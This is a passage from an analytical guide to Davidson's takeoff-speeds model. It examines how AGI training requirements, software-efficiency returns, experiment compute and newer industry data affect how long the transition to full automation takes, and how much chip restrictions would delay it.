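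The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also says that the model may overestimate the length of the transition if AI automates the tasks in AI research early in the gap, and underestimate it if AI automates them late. The reviewer thinks AI research is hard and needs creativity, but also involves a lot of coding, measurable benchmarks and little physical work.

A restriction that starts at the 20% milestone would have less time to work if research was already 40% automated. Users can check this by reporting the transition for research tasks as well as for the economy.

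### Why easier AGI goes with faster transitions

In the Monte Carlo simulations, transitions tend to be shorter when AGI is easier to train. The next table compares transition lengths, in years, between the main analysis, where the median AGI training requirement is about 1e36 FLOP, and the one where it is about 1e31 FLOP.

| Percentile | Economy, 1e36 | Economy, 1e31 | Research, 1e36 | Research, 1e31 |
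|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

Davidson gives two reasons why a lower training requirement for AGI would shorten the transition. First, the gap between the 20% milestone and AGI cannot be wider than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI, which is smaller when the requirement is low. Second, AI reaches the 20% milestone sooner, when the largest training run still uses only a small part of the world's compute and developers have more room to scale.

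His estimates for particular requirements reflect both reasons. His best guess for the gap is 2 to 3 OOMs if the requirement is 1e30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it is 1e38 or more. He expects 1 to 3 OOMs of room if AI reaches the 20% milestone before 2030, and 1 to 2 OOMs if it does so later. The dividing line is a 20% level of about 2e29 effective FLOP, the amount he thought a billion-dollar training run would use in 2030.

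By hand calculation, narrowing the gap accounts for most of the effect. With a gap of 5.5 OOMs and 1 OOM of room, the transition takes 11.1 years without AI automation. Narrowing the gap to 2.5 OOMs reduces it to 3.7 years. Adding a second OOM of room then shortens it by only another 0.2 years at the default growth rate, because the share cannot rise fast enough to use it. If the share grows 110% a year, the transition falls to 2.8 years.

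The relationship in the Monte Carlo results is partly assumed, because Davidson correlated low training requirements with narrow gaps and fast investment growth. The link would be weaker without those correlations, so the results are not independent evidence for them.

The link is also weaker for research tasks than for the economy as a whole. Lowering the median requirement shortens the median transition by about 40% for the economy but only 14% for research (calculated by hand), and the 10th percentile for research rises slightly. The time AI takes to take over AI research should therefore differ less between easy and hard AGI than the headline figures imply.

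Economic growth is another way to measure the length of the transition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. The playground's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a 74% probability of this, which falls to 49% with the lower training requirement. A restriction that lengthened the transition should raise this probability, so it is also worth recording from a Monte Carlo run. Because the model ignores deployment delays, the change between two runs is more informative than either percentage alone.

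In the announcement post, Davidson also considered a short transition more likely when the compute requirement was lower. His personal probability of a transition shorter than one year was about 25% with a median requirement of 1e36 FLOP and about 40% with a median of 1e31. He found it hard to make the model produce a transition longer than ten years unless the requirement was at least 1e38.

If AGI is easy to train and the training share is still far below its ceiling, preventing a rapid scale-up could affect the transition more than slowing chip production or hardware research, because those slowdowns would have little time to take effect.

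### A narrower gap with the same training requirement

The link between easy AGI and fast transitions is easy to confuse with the effect of narrowing the gap. If the AGI training requirement stays fixed and only the gap narrows, the transition gets shorter but full automation comes later. The reviewer calls this effect counter-intuitive and asks Davidson to point it out wherever he compares "aggressive" and "conservative" scenarios, since a narrow gap is aggressive for the transition length and conservative for the date of full automation.

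Full automation comes later because AI starts speeding up research later. In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening the transition by two years in this way delayed full automation by three years. These figures imply a delay of about five years to the 20% milestone (hand calculation).

A restriction that lapses also delays full automation and shortens the transition, but for a different reason. The gap is as wide as before, and developers cross it faster because they have more room to scale. A user who sees this pattern should first check that the gap is identical in both runs, because if it changed along with the supply of compute, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

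A restriction does not change the gap in the model, but a long one might in reality. Davidson gives a lower estimate of the gap because companies find it hard to automate only part of a job. They have to reorganise the work around the AI, and a fast transition gives them little time. If a restriction stretched the transition over decades, companies could put weaker AI to use, which would bring the 20% milestone forward and widen the gap.

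Slow progress could also make the remaining tasks easier to automate. Once a company has standardised its work around AI for some tasks, a less capable system may be able to do the neighbouring ones. Davidson thinks that including this effect would make both very fast and very slow transitions less likely. The model keeps the requirement for each task fixed however long people have to adapt, so when a restricted run produces a transition of several decades, that estimate may be too long.

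## How software progress and newer data change the result

The transition lengths calculated so far assume that software efficiency grows at 31% a year regardless of chip supply. Newer estimates of that rate are several times higher. Faster software progress weakens the effect of a compute restriction, because algorithms supply more of the growth in effective compute. The size of this effect depends on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without more chips to test them on.

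### When software speeds up on fixed hardware

When AI rather than people does the research, better algorithms increase the number of researchers, because doubling the algorithms' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson shows that whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research, r.

Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double cumulative research. That doubling raises software efficiency by a factor of 2^r, so the same chips can now run 1,000 × 2^r researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work. With exactly 2,000 researchers, it takes another year. With more than 2,000, it takes less than a year, and every later doubling is quicker still. The threshold for this acceleration is r = 1, and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the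 one before.

The table applies this to Davidson's default of 1.25, the 2.5 he derived from image classifiers and halved to get that default, and the ends of his Monte Carlo range (0.8 and 5). All the results are hand calculations.

| r | AI researchers after one year | Time for the next doubling of research | Share of research AI must do before software accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,740 | 13.8 months | Never accelerates |
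| 1.25 | 2,380 | 10.1 months | 80% |
| 2.5 | 5,660 | 4.2 months | 40% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 23 days | 20% |

The last column extends the threshold to the period when people still do part of the research. In the simple formula for research input, AI's contribution to growth is f, the fraction of tasks it has automated, times the growth of effective compute. If physical compute is fixed, effective compute grows only as fast as software, so one extra percentage point of software growth adds f points to the growth of research input, which adds r × f points to software growth. The feedback sustains itself once r × f exceeds 1. Below that level, it still raises software growth. With r at 1.25 and half the tasks automated, software growth on fixed chips settles at 42% a year instead of 31% (hand calculation). The bottlenecks in the full model raise these thresholds.

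Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In Davidson's example, r is 0.5 and each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as long as the last. If the fastest doubling took a week, efficiency would still rise 16-fold over the next 30 weeks. When r is above 1, progress accelerates only temporarily, because the model lowers r as software approaches its physical limits.

The playground applies a parallelisation penalty, an exponent on each year's research input, so software progress accelerates only if r × penalty > 1. As with hardware, a stronger penalty requires a higher r to fit the historical data. If the preset combines an r of 1.25 with a penalty of 0.7 and the code does not rescale them, the product is 0.88 and software progress slows on fixed hardware. Keeping the product at 1.25 would require an r of about 1.8 (hand calculations).

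#### What fewer chips do to the starting speed

A restriction slows the first doublings but does not change the threshold. Davidson imagines that developers train AGI with 1e32 effective FLOP over four months and then use a tenth of that compute, which is enough to run 100 million AI researchers. He guesses that doubling software efficiency would by then take 4 million researcher-years, which 100 million researchers could complete in about two weeks. He rounds this up to about a month.

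If the world has a tenth as many chips, AGI arrives only when algorithms are ten times better, because the requirement is in effective compute. The chips can then run as many AI researchers as before. But with r at 1.25, reaching those algorithms takes 6.3 times as much cumulative research. The next doubling is also 6.3 times as much work, so it takes about three months instead of two weeks (hand calculation). This assumes that research consists only of thinking. If it also requires experiments, the restricted world has a tenth of the physical compute to run them on.

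#### Davidson's odds

Davidson puts the chance that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware at about 65%, and guesses that the acceleration would last for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of improvement. He starts from the compute needed to run an image classifier of fixed accuracy, which fell 18-fold from 2012 to 2017. Comparing that fall with the growth of computer vision research implies an r of 2.9.

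He then reduces it in three steps. Research on this benchmark probably grew faster than research in the field as a whole, which lowers r to 2.2. Researchers had paid little attention to efficiency before 2012, so part of the gain may have been a one-off, which lowers r to 1.7. Finally, he expects r to fall by a third before AGI arrives, which leaves it at 1.1. Because that is so close to the threshold, he calls the odds even.

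Those figures count only ways to run AI of the same ability with less compute. AI researchers would also design more capable AI, which raises his estimate of r to about 3 and the probability to 85%. He then lowers r to 2 and the probability to 70% because compute for experiments may run short. He subtracts the last five points because some algorithms may improve only when developers use more compute. Most of these adjustments are judgement calls, and an r of 1.1 leaves almost no margin for error in any of them.

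### Whether the simulation includes experiments

A chip restriction could slow software research by leaving less compute for experiments. Davidson's documents conflict on whether the simulation includes this effect. In the main text of the *Takeoff speeds report*, he writes that a constant fraction of software research tasks uses physical compute. In a footnote to the same chapter, he writes that the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments, and in an appendix he gives physical capital a role in hardware research "but not software R&D".

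The most likely explanation is that experiments were added late. In another appendix, Davidson suggests modelling experiments by assigning a fraction of the research tasks to physical compute, and says he believes Epoch AI is investigating such a model. In the finished summary, which Open Philanthropy published, he describes this as a feature of the simulation, with compute playing the role that equipment plays in hardware research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is consistent with this, since it lists capital as an input to all three production functions, but its overview does not define capital for software research.

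The summary is the most specific of these documents and describes the finished model, so the simulation probably includes experiments. Users can check this by setting the AGI training requirement so high that AI automates almost nothing, then running the model with and without growth in chip production. Any sizeable difference in software efficiency between the two runs would have to come from experiments.

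The size of the effect is harder to establish. Suppose Davidson's hundredfold ceiling on hardware research without extra equipment also applies to software research when the compute for experiments is fixed, and that cumulative research was growing 25% a year beforehand. By hand calculation, with r at 1.25, software efficiency would rise about 60-fold in the first year after AI reached the ceiling and would be 1,000 times the starting level after ten years. The last nine years would therefore add fewer orders of magnitude than the first. A shortage of experiments could end the acceleration and still allow a very large increase in software efficiency.

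### How much research depends on experiments

Davidson's argument that experiments would not block progress early on depends on how many of them each improvement takes. If doubling software efficiency always took the same number of experiments, the compute required would fall over time, because each experiment would need half as much compute after every doubling. If each doubling took twice as many experiments as the last, the compute required would stay the same and a fixed stock of chips would be enough. Compute would run short only if the number of experiments grew faster than that, which he thinks is unlikely.

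The argument is weaker for improvements that make AI more capable, since experiments on more capable systems may not need less compute. Davidson would be surprised if experiments blocked acceleration at the start, but not if they did so after a couple of orders of magnitude. He also concedes that compute for experiments grew exponentially throughout the period his data cover. If half of the gains in image classification depended on that growth, r would have been 1.45 on fixed hardware instead of 2.9.

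#### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs are substitutes, but if the ratio barely moves, companies need them in fairly fixed proportions.

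The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress. In their baseline analysis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, a chip freeze would do little to stop AI researchers from improving software.

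Their second analysis gave the opposite result. As AI systems grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced total research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

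The data cannot show which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. But if the baseline analysis were correct, adding training compute as a control should not have changed its result, and the result changed completely.

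In the FTM, a high r is not enough for software progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Any finite, positive r implies that they get harder to find. Davidson's hundredfold ceiling for hardware research, where equipment has a weight of 0.3, implies a σ of about 0.8 (hand calculation). If σ is similar for software research, the simulation cannot sustain acceleration on permanently frozen compute at any value of r in the Monte Carlo range.

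The second analysis also implies that the type of restriction matters. It measures experiments relative to the size of training runs, so a policy that shrinks training runs without limiting chips would increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. A freeze on all compute would leave that number unchanged if companies kept dividing their compute in the same way. The freeze would start to limit progress when AI multiplied the amount of research labour but not the number of experiments.

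Whitfill and Wu refer readers to a 2025 post by Davidson for a summary of the debate. Those who think labour can substitute for compute argue that more labour can go into designing and selecting experiments, so that each one yields more, and into small trials that improve the large ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test ideas at scale. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cited Whitfill and Wu on the possible compute bottleneck but left it out of its own model of AI research.

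#### Improvements that work only at scale

Fixed compute could slow software progress even if experiments required no compute. Some new algorithms are barely better than old ones when run with little compute but much better when run with more. In Davidson's illustration, one algorithm beats another by 5% at 1e9 FLOP per second and by about 80% at ten times that. Developers who never got the additional compute would miss most of the improvement.

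Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman commissioned a test of this idea that compared two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, on old and new amounts of compute. Stockfish led by about 1,000 rating points on the smaller budget and 800 on one a hundred times larger, so it did not need more compute to show its advantage. But Stockfish could match Fritz with 100 times less compute on the smaller budget and about 500 times less on the larger one. This reduction in compute is closer to the FTM's definition of software efficiency than the rating lead is, and it supports the view that part of the progress depends on scale.

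*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives stronger evidence from language models. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of the period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, whose advantage grows with training compute.

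If future gains follow the same pattern, limits on the size of training runs would also reduce measured software progress. The FTM leaves this out because it multiplies physical compute by the same efficiency figure whatever the size of the run. Its simulated delay from a training limit would therefore be too short in this respect.

### Newer data on the inputs

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That is a continuous rate of 179%, which doubles efficiency every four and a half months. Davidson's rate is 31%, which doubles it every 2.2 years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic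 released in 2026 used fewer than 1e26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so progress can come mainly from algorithms and still depend on chips.

Physical inputs have also grown faster than Davidson expected. The table compares his figures with estimates by Epoch AI.

| Input | Davidson's figure | Epoch AI's figure |
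|---|---|---|
| Growth in the world's compute | 1.6-fold a year just after wake-up | 3.3-fold a year since 2022, AI chips only |
| Largest training run | 3e24 FLOP in 2022 | 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 |
| Spending | $20 billion on AI chips in 2022 | More than $400 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025 |

The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because Davidson's growth rate covers all computing and the cloud companies' spending includes buildings and power as well as chips. But when he wrote, he gave $100 billion of AI chips as an example of an order that nobody could fill at any price, and the industry has since grown well past that scale.

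#### Whether wake-up has already happened

Wake-up seems to have happened, judging by the growth of investment. The compute used in the largest training run grew roughly fivefold a year between 2022 and 2025, a continuous rate of about 160% a year. The model's default growth rates just after wake-up for chips, FLOP per dollar and the training share add up to only 120% (hand calculation).

The model triggers wake-up at a level of AI ability, though, and whether AI has reached that level depends almost entirely on how fast software improves. Interpolating between the 1% level (about 1e30 effective FLOP) and the 20% level (1e32) puts the 6% needed for wake-up at about 1.6e31. If algorithms had improved sixfold every year from 2020 to 2026, a training run the size of Grok 4's would equal 2.3e31 effective FLOP with 2026 algorithms, just past the trigger. A run of 1e26 FLOP would equal 4.7e30,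 slightly short of it. At Davidson's rate of 31% a year, even the larger run would come to only 3.2e27, nearly 4 OOMs short (all hand calculations).

A user who thinks wake-up has already happened can lower the 6% trigger until wake-up occurs at the right date in the model. A restriction that starts after that date can't postpone wake-up. The default growth rates after wake-up also need to be raised, because the industry has already exceeded them.

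### Recalculating the transition

The next table repeats the hand calculation of the transition, with a gap of 4 OOMs, 1 OOM of room to scale and no AI automation. It compares the default growth in chips and FLOP per dollar with a freeze on both. The middle row halves the growth rate that Ho and colleagues found, as Davidson did with the rate for image classifiers, in case progress is slower towards AGI than on benchmarks.

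| Growth in software efficiency | Transition with default hardware growth | Transition with hardware frozen | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% a year | 7.4 years | 22.3 years | 14.9 |
| 90% a year | 4.6 years | 7.7 years | 3.1 |
| 179% a year (sixfold) | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 0.9 |

At the 2022 rate of software progress, chips and FLOP per dollar account for two thirds of the growth that remains once the training share reaches its ceiling, so freezing them triples the length of the transition. With sixfold software gains, they account for only about a quarter, so a temporary halt to hardware progress also causes less delay. The 20-month halt delayed full automation by about 13 months at the old rate and would delay it by about 5 months at the new one (hand calculation).

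These figures assume that total compute stays constant when chip production is held constant. If old chips stayed in use and the stock kept growing, the transition would take about 15 years at the 2022 rate of software progress and 3.3 years with sixfold gains.

Updating only the software rate also makes a freeze look weaker than it is, because hardware has been growing faster too. If compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, the transition takes 2.5 years without a restriction. With a freeze it still takes 3.9 years, so the freeze adds 1.4 years, compared with 0.9 when only the software rate is updated (hand calculations).

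#### If software gains need more compute

The bottom row of the table holds only if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year after compute stops growing. The evidence on experiments and scale gives reason to doubt that. If software growth halved when compute stopped growing, the transition would take 7.7 years, 4.8 years longer than without the restriction. If it fell by nine tenths, the transition would take about 39 years (hand calculations).

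That range is far wider than the uncertainty about any hardware input. If software progress is fast, the effect of a compute restriction therefore depends mainly on how much of that progress researchers could achieve with the chips they already have. That amount may also change during the freeze. While the training share is still rising, the largest run can grow tenfold on existing chips, so improvements that work only at scale could continue for about three years before they ran out.

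#### Entering faster software in the playground

A user can reach software growth of 179% a year by raising either r or the growth of research input, but the choice affects how much research AI must automate before software progress on fixed chips accelerates. If research input keeps growing at 25% a year, r must be 7.2, which is above the top of the Monte Carlo range. Acceleration would then start once AI had automated 14% of research, before the transition began. Keeping r at 1.25 requires research input to more than quadruple each year, and acceleration would not start until AI had automated 80% of research (hand calculations).

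Davidson cites estimates that research grows by 20% to 42% a year, depending on the field. These are far below fourfold and favour a higher r. But if growing compute produced part of the measured progress, a high r would attribute to researchers some gains that a compute freeze would remove. Setting r to 7.2 would then make a restriction look nearly useless by assumption. It is safer to run the restriction at several values of r and report the growth in software efficiency that each one produces before AI contributes much.

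The AI Futures Model, which the group behind AI 2027 released in December 2025, represents the dependence on compute more directly. It divides an AI company's compute between training, experiments and running AI that does research, and both experiments and AI labour affect how fast software improves. Its developers assume a division instead of calculating the best one, partly because "best" is hard to define when compute spent on experiments today improves a training run later. A company facing a chip shortage might move compute between these uses, which a fixed division would not capture.
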